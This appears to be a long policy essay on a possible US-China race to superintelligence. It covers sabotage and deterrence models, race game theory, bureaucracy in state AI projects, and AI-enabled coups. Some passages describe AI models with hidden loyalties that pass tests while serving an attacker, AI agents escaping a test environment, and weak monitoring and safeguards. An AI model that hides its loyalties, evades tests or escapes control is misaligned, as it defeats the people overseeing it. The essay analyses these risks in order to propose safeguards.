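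Damaging a project is easier than stopping it, because a lab can keep copies of its weights in several places and replace broken chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, but that worm only delayed Iran's enrichment programme. If each successful attack set the leading project back two weeks, a rival would need about 14 of them to make up a 6.5-month lead, and the project's defenders would learn from each one.

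*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a rival could threaten other targets long before the project was complete. But threatening unrelated targets is ordinary coercion between nuclear powers. It works only if the rival seems willing to risk a war, and the leading state can make similar threats in return.

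The rival must also act in time. A country building a nuclear weapon eventually has to enrich uranium or make plutonium, but AI research has no such clear threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear fully autonomous AI research, which a lab can approach gradually, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research shows. If research ran at ten times its old pace, a lab would make 20 months of old-pace progress in the two months a government might take to confirm the danger and decide on a response. A government that acted much earlier might attack an ordinary commercial model.

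Limiting escalation may be the hardest condition to meet. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They cite a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash on the risks of preventive attack and Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. However, they think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

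An older case supports their doubts. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as evidence that states contemplate preventive action. But the United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with then, whereas both countries have them now.

Fear of secret sabotage could also cause a crisis by mistake. If a training run fails because of a software bug, the lab may suspect a foreign attack and its government may retaliate. The more governments talk about sabotage as a normal tool, the more plausible this suspicion becomes.

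Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' data centres. They say they are only describing how states will behave, much as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. This reply answers the moral objection better than the practical ones. For those, they propose inspections, clear warnings and larger arsenals of cyberweapons, but governments have yet to agree on or build most of these. Their claim that mutual deterrence already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers is therefore hard to accept. Sabotage could well delay a project, but a government that wants dominance badly enough may expect to survive the delay.

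### When an attack looks better than waiting

A simple inequality shows when a government might prefer an attack. Let p be the chance that waiting ends in disaster, because the rival either dominates everyone or loses control of its AI, and let L be the loss if that happens. An attack has a certain cost c, a chance k of stopping the project, and a chance w of starting a major war, which would cause a loss W. If a failed attack leaves p unchanged, attacking looks better than waiting when:

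k × p × L > c + w × W

The left side is the expected loss the attack prevents, and the right side is the expected loss it causes. The figures below are illustrative, with L set at 100.

| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost (c) | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of a major war (w) | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of stopping the project (k) | 20% | 80% |
| Attack looks better if p is above, when W = 100 | 15% | 44% |
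| Attack looks better if p is above, when W = 200 | 25% | 81% |

A government could therefore find a cyberattack attractive long before it would consider a missile strike, even though the cyberattack is much less likely to work. On these figures, a government that thinks a major war would be three times as bad as losing the race would never prefer a missile strike, even if it were certain that the rival would succeed.

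If fortifying a data centre cuts a missile strike's chance of success from 80% to 40%, a rival needs to be about 88% sure of disaster, instead of 44%, before it prefers to attack. But a rival that sees construction begin has a reason to attack before the site is finished, while a strike is still more likely to work.

The leading state can also make an attack less attractive by lowering p. It might accept inspections, limit what its systems can do, or credibly promise others a share of the results. Even poor security could help, because a rival that can copy the project has less to fear from it.

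### How a race makes both sides less careful

A rival that decides to race may have to neglect safety to make up for weaker technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

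A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if a disaster happens. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 minus its enmity. An enmity of 0 means a team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by d, their enmity is e, and the leader chooses safety level s. The other team can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

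s − d ≤ s × (1 − e), which means that s ≤ d / e

So the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting its rival is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, that level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

| Lead | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.2 | If enmity is 0.5 | If enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
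| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. The average lead is then one-third. If the teams know both capabilities, the average safety level is also one-third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If they know neither capability, both do best by choosing a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. With enmity of 0.5, the chance is 42% if they know both capabilities and zero if they know neither.

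This is because a team that knows it is slightly behind can be sure of winning by giving up a little safety, so the leader has to give up nearly all of its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by making the same sacrifice. Information helps when it reveals a large lead, but close races are common enough in this example to outweigh that benefit.

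This result concerns only knowledge of capabilities. Checking safety could have a different effect, because inspectors who could prove that both teams were being careful might remove the reason to cut corners. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that the teams race only once, so it probably exaggerates the danger if rivals can catch up later.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that additional teams can increase the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects that dismissed concerns about safety. Few of the 72 could compete with the largest labs today, but one that stole a leading model would be much closer to catching up.

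### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would risk starting a great-power war, losing control of the AI, and ending democracy in the country that won.

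Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which an American project could avoid provoking a war. Rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no competitor to race against. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be very hard to hide. Rivals might also think they had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who were losing an AI race regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

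Many people describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
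| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the other state holds back with probability q, then holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above one-ninth, or about 11%. On these figures, inspections could be far from perfect and still give both states enough confidence to cooperate.

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other wouldn't race. If it were 11, racing would always be better and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters and opponents of a national project therefore disagree more about how good winning would be than about game theory. Someone who expects a winner to keep control of its AI and remain a democracy will choose a much higher number than Katzke and Futerman do.

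Mistrust of a rival can lead a state to race even if it fears its own project. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government considers Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will go ahead because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5%.

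Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an arms control agreement on superintelligence. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian technology and when inspections don't expose other secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it needs the very largest data centres, and that states could keep those separate from military computers. They admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

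Civilian AI may already be harder to distinguish from a superintelligence project than was supposed. Companies sell the same general models that they increasingly use for AI research, and they also use their largest data centres for commercial work. An inspector might have to examine what a model is doing as well as the size of the data centre, which could expose commercial or military secrets.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint would last, because armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They think states will keep such an agreement only if they can threaten to disable a violator's project. But Katzke and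 Futerman think fear of the race itself may be enough.

Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted nearly all of the story about a Chinese race for superintelligence. Washington has not behaved consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell fairly advanced chips to China under certain conditions. But China might start racing if it believed the United States was trying to dominate it.

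They expect a ban on superintelligence to become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to build it. Cooperation on safety research might succeed where a ban fails, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. They compare this to how the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. One country can start sharing safety research without waiting for a treaty.

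### Whether a clear lead would deter rivals

Supporters of an American project think a large lead could make the world safer, because China would be more likely to accept a settlement if it saw it could not win. Aschenbrenner adds that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its extra time for safety work at the most dangerous moment. The race model supports this, because a team with a larger lead can be more careful without falling behind.

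However, the same lead removes one of a rival's reasons not to attack, which is that it still expects to win without attacking. A rival that knows it is losing may prefer sabotage or war. In the inequality above, a larger American lead raises p. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume both that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

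They also doubt that an American government would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A country that feels secure in its lead might use the time to extend it instead.

The United States had a complete nuclear monopoly when it proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union still refused. A lead of about six months in AI, which rivals can steal or imitate, gives China less reason to give in than the Soviet Union had. Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger if the United States could first secure its labs and show that it would keep its promises.

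### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, except that Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks cover only systems far beyond human ability.

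Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, the week before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. He expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing and should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

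The warning channel could help in the situations that make sabotage dangerous. If an AI escaped from a lab and attacked foreign computers, the lab's government could say that it had not ordered the attack. If a training run failed suspiciously, the two sides could talk before either retaliated. But each side would have to believe the other, and a government that had ordered an attack would probably deny it.

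The exchange of testing methods is close to what Rendall and colleagues recommend, and it does not require either country to stop. The plans include neither data centre inspections nor a limit on training, so neither government would gain much assurance that the other was not trying to build superintelligence first. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

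## How domestic institutions slow the project and restrain its controllers

A government's own rules can slow a state-led AI project enough that it loses its lead, even if no foreign rival interferes. Some of these rules only waste time, but others also let officials, judges, legislators and staff stop the project's leaders from misusing it. A government that removes them all to move faster may therefore make it easier for a few people to take power.

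### What slows a government project

In 2025 most American civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 a year, while leading AI researchers could earn millions at a company. Contractors can pay more than this limit, so it would hurt a government laboratory much more than a consortium of companies.

New staff would also have to wait for security clearances. In late 2024 a top-secret clearance took about eight months, which is longer than the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American lead over China. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, who usually cannot get one. The government could let people start on temporary clearances, but it would risk letting in spies.

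Secret projects often keep each team from learning what the others do, so that one spy cannot discover everything. The teams may then repeat each other's work or make dangerous mistakes. During the Manhattan Project, the army did not tell workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge what their material was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos visited the plant and realised that the workers might store enough enriched uranium in one place to start a nuclear reaction. The army then had to let Feynman explain the physics to the workers. In AI research, a team that cannot read about another team's failed experiments may use scarce compute to repeat them.

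Purchasing rules add delays. American agencies usually have to invite competing bids, and a company that loses can protest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has up to 100 days to decide the protest, and the company can also go to court.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that political choice is a larger problem, because officials would decide which companies and technical ideas deserve support, whereas market competition tests many and shows which ones work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also predicts that a single project would be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. This would matter more if AI research needed a new idea than if it only needed more chips.

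Several agencies already share responsibility for AI in the United States. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to make its recommendations and that Clayton's priorities include how companies report incidents. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect American AI from foreign agents and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). So far these bodies mostly advise and investigate. If a project needed approval from all of them,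 it would have to wait for the slowest one to decide.

A new president can also abandon a predecessor's programme. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. President Obama cancelled President Bush's Moon programme after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. Congress can interrupt work too. In autumn 2025 a budget dispute closed much of the government for 43 days, and the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons sent about 1,400 staff home. If a project working at ten times the old pace stopped for 43 days, it would lose as much progress as it once made in 14 months.

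Even moderate delays can use up a lead. A project that is 6.5 months ahead and has two years of work left loses its whole lead if bureaucracy makes the work take 27% longer. The same delay would cancel the six or seven months that a government might gain by merging four labs.

McBride (2025) argues in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that only a capable bureaucracy can do things like double a country's energy generation or manage an economy that AI has disrupted. He rejects the idea that bureaucracy is an obstacle to AI. He considers China's digital government very effective, and thinks the United States has no clear vision for using AI in government, partly because of its federal system. His argument is mainly about using AI rather than inventing it, but being able to build power stations quickly would also help a state's AI project.

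### A fast programme and a slow one

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began on 15 May 2020 with almost $10 billion. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, 210 days later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. But companies had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, short of the programme's target of 300 million.

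The government saved time by paying companies to overlap steps they normally do one after another. It supported six possible vaccines and paid for production before anyone knew which of them worked, so it was bound to waste some of the money. It also used the Defense Production Act to get manufacturers scarce supplies. The companies still did the research. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses.

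The Pentagon spent more than five years arranging to buy cloud computing that companies were already selling to other customers. In September 2017 it began planning JEDI, a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It invited bids in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had turned the Pentagon against it, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it signed new contracts worth up to $9 billion in total with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

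An AI project could copy much of what made Warp Speed fast by leaving the research to companies, paying for data centres before their exact use was clear, and giving its suppliers priority. However, a vaccine trial has a clear result, and nobody has an equally clear test for AGI. Warp Speed also worked in public, so it did not have to stop its scientists from talking to each other. It could succeed even if some of the companies it backed failed, but a centralised project would not have that backup. Almost everybody could see why a vaccine was urgent in 2020, while people may not agree that AI is urgent until very late.

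Warp Speed also kept its independent regulator. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration insisted on about two months of safety data after the final dose, over White House objections. The programme could withstand this delay. An AI project whose research had sped up greatly would lose far more progress in two months, so its reviewers would have to work much faster or do most of their checking while the research continued.

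### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to run ministries and engineers to keep networks working. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody.

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The court credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Machines that followed the same orders without hesitating might have kept the legislators out.

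The number of people who know about a plan affects how likely it is to stay secret. If each of n people has a 1% chance of exposing it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person involved in a plot independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 95% for 300 people, 26% for 30 and 5% for five. Real plotters would choose people they trust, which lowers the chance of exposure. People also can't expose a plan they don't understand. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

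A leak can bring in courts and legislators who would otherwise not have known or acted. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled the collection illegal, and Congress ended it. But the agency had been collecting the records for almost 12 years before the leak.

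### How AI could remove this need

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a state by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make this possible.

A leader could weaken domestic restraints by replacing people with AI systems loyal only to him. A general or an official may refuse an order out of conscience, concern for their career or duty to the law. An AI system has only the loyalties that its developers manage to give it. If a president could fill an army and a civil service with systems that always obeyed him, he would no longer have to persuade the people they replaced. The US military has already automated some of this work. According to CSET, the Pentagon's Project Maven has let about 20 people do targeting work that once took about 2,000.

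AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while secretly working for someone else, perhaps the head of the lab that trained them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes models that would pursue an attacker's goals in many situations, without waiting for a particular signal. It reports that over 60% of US federal employees now use AI every day, so a disloyal model could influence many decisions. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, a hidden loyalty might also pass from one model to the next.

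The third danger is that only a few people have access to the most capable systems. Such a group could run many copies of an AI that surpassed human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons design, while the people who might resist had only weaker systems. In the past, a group needed thousands of experts to match this ability, and they could object to what it was doing.

Each of these dangers makes the others worse. If few outsiders can examine a model, for example, they are less likely to discover a hidden loyalty in it.

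The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A leader who had replaced soldiers and officials with machines would have nobody left to stop the machines if they disobeyed him. This risk might make a careful leader hesitate, especially after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, but a reckless one might go ahead and end up handing power to the AI.

The argument is mostly about AI that does not exist yet. Project Maven needs fewer analysts, but people still fly aircraft, guard bases and arrest suspects. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists the possibility that power stays distributed by default as one argument against working on the problem. This is plausible as long as many parties have similar AI and governments still depend on human soldiers, but less so if one project gets far ahead and keeps its best systems to itself.

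### Whether existing checks would still work

Courts can stop a leader only if someone brings a case in time and officials obey the ruling. When President Truman seized steel mills, the owners could sue at once because the seizure was public. They got their mills back 55 days after the seizure because Truman obeyed the Supreme Court. A judge can't rule on a secret instruction to an AI unless someone reveals it, and a president who no longer needs human officials may find it easier to ignore a ruling.

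Legislatures can demand documents and refuse funding. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, following the elections of 3 November 2026. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings on AI safety incidents early in 2027, and reports that senior House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also expects closer scrutiny of data centres and their demand for electricity. Such scrutiny could slow a project as well as restrain it.

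Passing new laws will be much harder, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). By the day after the election, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats, counting independents who vote with them, according to Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. Congress can refuse to fund a project without such a large majority, because the president needs its approval to spend. But that gives it little power over a project that runs mostly on private investment, as American AI development does now.

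The elections also showed that voters can weaken a president within two years, but a project whose research had sped up greatly could gain a large lead and use it between elections.

A divided military can stop a coup because the plotters have to win over several services and commanders, who may not trust each other. AI would weaken this check if every service relied on the same model, because its copies would probably all obey an order or all refuse it.

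Staff at AI labs have some power because companies still need them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response. But protests at one company may not stop a government project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon found other contractors and expanded the project. Staff can also protect a leader from other checks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

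Automating a lab would remove many of the people who might object, even if nobody was planning a coup. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to give researchers less to do, because AI is cheaper and people may slow it down. Today dozens or hundreds of people may see what goes into a major model. If only a few directors did, they could more easily change the model in secret, and a government or a criminal could take over the lab by threatening or bribing them.

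Automation might at first lead a lab to want more staff rather than fewer, since each person would be more productive. The lab could also assign some of its AI systems to look for misconduct and report it, but that would help only if the leaders under suspicion couldn't change those systems or suppress their reports.

A company's terms of use are a weak check when the government can go to a competitor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that after dropping Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to a contract with OpenAI that permits autonomous kill chains, in which AI carries out every step from choosing a target to attacking it. If four companies each independently had a 70% chance of refusing a job, the chance that all four would refuse is 24%. Terms of use would restrain a government much more if one company were far ahead of the others, but then that company would have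 a dangerous amount of power itself.

### The case against training AGI in secret

Most of these checks depend on somebody outside the project knowing what it can do. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that by default almost nobody outside would know. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear public anger, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down.

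Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making sure the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and what the AI was for. They would decide, for example, whether it should help identify employees who leak, and whether it should disobey leaders who had become corrupt.

Kokotajlo expects the people running a secret AI project to tell the president about it. If he didn't know, a whistleblower could alarm him and he might shut it down. But if he had already agreed to protect the project from China, he would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help discredit anyone who spoke out. Involving an elected president might therefore make a secret project less accountable.

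The Manhattan Project is his main precedent. Its leaders tried to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating wasteful military spending, asked about the project's plants but dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned about the bomb in detail only after he became president in 1945. Secrecy therefore kept American legislators from overseeing the project, while Stalin learned a great deal about it from his spies.

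Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make an AI race worse. He changed his mind because he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse so much power. He proposes that developers publish their best internal test results and their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, let employees criticise those reasons in public, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use their internal models under close monitoring. He does not want developers to publish model weights.

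He concedes that this would inform some dangerous people sooner. A project could also lose more of its lead than he suggests. A rival that learns that a method works can concentrate on it even without the details, and 10,000 users give many more opportunities to spies and to people who train copies of a model on its outputs. His case is strongest for publishing what systems can do and who controls them, since neither would show a rival how to build them, and weaker for giving thousands of outsiders access to the newest model.

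### One-party states

In a one-party state, courts, legislatures, elections and the press can do little to restrain the ruler, so he would not need AI to overcome them. But he still depends on generals, security chiefs and senior party members, and these insiders are usually the greatest danger to him. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) found that insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds, of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

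In China the army belongs to the Communist Party, not the state. Xi Jinping had the presidency's term limits removed in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of its highest-ranking generals. Xi can dismiss commanders but needs people to replace them. Loyal AI could reduce that need, and reliable monitoring of officials would help him detect disloyalty earlier. A one-party state starts with fewer obstacles, so it might be able to put power in very few hands with AI that is less advanced.

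Hidden loyalties threaten a dictator too. If his army depends on AI, the engineers who train the AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves or one of his rivals. He has good reason to employ several competing teams and have each inspect the others' work, which would slow his project. He might also keep AI out of his most important security forces.

Under one-party rule, a ruler can ignore lawsuits and order ministries to cooperate, and no election will bring in a new government to cancel his plans. But one-party rule can slow a project in other ways, because officials who fear punishment may hide failures and the ruler may promote the most loyal people over the most able. A democracy has more checks on power to lose in an AI-enabled coup, but it also has more people who could notice one in advance.

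### The price of removing obstacles

Some of the obstacles that slow a project do little to prevent abuse, while others do a lot.

| Obstacle | How it slows the project | How it restrains the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Pay limits | The best researchers work elsewhere | Hardly at all |
| Clearance backlogs | New staff wait for months | Hardly at all |
| Secrecy between teams | Teams repeat work and mistakes | It makes abuse easier to hide |
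| Competitive purchasing | Bids and lawsuits take time | Leaders cannot easily favour a loyal supplier |
| Approval by several agencies | The slowest agency sets the pace | Each agency can object or warn others |
| A large human staff | People work more slowly than AI | They can refuse or leak |
| Elections | A new government may cancel the work | Voters can remove the leaders |

A government could raise pay and speed up security clearances with little risk to democracy. Letting teams share more information would improve both speed and oversight, though it would make spying easier. Replacing staff with AI and bypassing other agencies could save far more time, but these changes would also do the most to help a small group gain power.

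An invented example shows how much removing the obstacles could raise the risk that a few people gain control. Take the workshop's 34% chance of state control, and suppose that with all the obstacles in place, the state has a 40% chance of gaining a large lead, a 30% chance of turning that lead into domination of other states, and a 30% chance that a few people then end up with the power. Suppose also that removing the obstacles raises the first and last of these three chances to 50%. The overall chance that the state dominates the others rises by a quarter, from about 4% to 5%, while the chance that a few people end up with that power more than doubles, from 1.2% to 2.6%.

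### Safeguards that cost little speed

Computers can log every instruction to an AI system almost for free. Reading the logs takes far more work, and Anthropic's staff already see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts its automatic system flags. Investigators could use AI to search the unread logs when they had a reason to. The project should send copies to inspectors its leaders cannot dismiss, because otherwise the people with the most to hide could delete the evidence.

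Requiring several people to authorise the most dangerous actions also causes little delay if such actions are rare. These actions include changing whom a model obeys, removing its restrictions and giving it control of weapons. If the project made ten such decisions a year and stopped all other work for two extra days each time, it would lose about 5% of its time. The people giving approval should come from different institutions, since five officials whom the president can dismiss provide little more protection than one.

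Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This might slow a project very little, because hardly any of its ordinary work is illegal. In principle, it is also compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use". But deciding what is lawful is difficult, because a leader could declare an emergency, obtain a favourable opinion from his own lawyers or claim that a court had approved his order. An AI that obeyed him too readily would offer no protection, but one that refused too often might fail in a real emergency. The AI could ask a court or a second authority to confirm orders that would affect elections, the legislature or the use of force at home.

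Such rules help only if the model follows them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing models for suspicious behaviour and searching their weights for signs of tampering. A model with a hidden loyalty might behave well in a test, and researchers do not yet understand weights well enough to be sure of finding that loyalty there. Audits by several independent teams would help, and the teams could do most of their work while the project continued its research.

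Congress, the courts and inspectors could also have access to AI nearly as capable as the project's own, because with a much weaker system they might not understand what the project was doing. This access would use some compute and give spies more places from which to steal the model, but it would delay research very little.

Forethought doubts that a single project would keep to its own safeguards once it became powerful enough to ignore them. A company with competitors loses customers who distrust it, whereas a project with no competitors can simply change its policy. Safeguards would therefore have to be in place before the project gained a large lead, while its leaders still needed people who could insist on them.

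## One project, several projects or a multinational project

A government that wants a large lead in AI could merge its leading companies into one project, let them compete under regulation, or build a project with its allies. The choice affects how many developers race, how well they protect their models, and how many people could stop an abuse of power.

### The case for seeking a lead

People who want a single project usually assume that somebody will build superintelligence soon, and they would rather a democracy with time to spare built it than an authoritarian state or a company in a hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that competing labs would waste America's lead by racing each other. The leading American labs are so close that any of them would probably fall behind another if it stopped for three months to fix a safety problem. A single project, with an estimated lead of 6.5 months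 over China, could stop for three months and still be ahead.

Aschenbrenner also trusts governments with this much power more than he trusts companies. A chief executive, and perhaps a board, would control a company's superintelligence. A president faces courts, Congress and officers who can refuse illegal orders, although AI could weaken these checks. Aschenbrenner would bring in close allies, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, before offering China a settlement.

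Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same deal than to keep competing. In a later essay, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, he suggested that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help make better AI.

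Amodei has since put more emphasis on slowing down. In September 2026, ANI reported that his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. This is compatible with his 2024 strategy if democracies slow down together and still keep the best chips from China. But if their rivals don't slow down too, the coalition uses up the lead that the strategy depends on.

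### One project compared with several

In a 2024 research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several. They considered racing, speed, security and the concentration of power.

Combining Western developers into a single project would reduce racing between them. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project may still compete, and regulators can restrain separate companies. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and customers may prefer the safer product if they can identify it.

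Merging the American labs could ease or intensify the race with China. A merger would pool American compute and might extend the United States' lead, giving it more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the American project. And if the US government had merged the labs to beat China, its leaders might find it politically impossible to stop at the crucial moment, however far ahead they were.

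Pooled compute would give research a single boost, which bureaucracy and the loss of competition could cancel within a few years.

A single project has an obvious security advantage, since a thief who wants a leading model needs to break into only the least careful of several labs. Suppose a foreign agency has an independent 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of four labs. It then has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A single project with the same defences would have only a 36% chance of losing its weights, even after two such attempts.

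A single centralised project might face many more attempts to steal its models because it would be a more valuable target, and these might come earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect, and the government could instead help several companies improve their security. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think that centralising would do more to keep models away from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the strongest motive to steal them.

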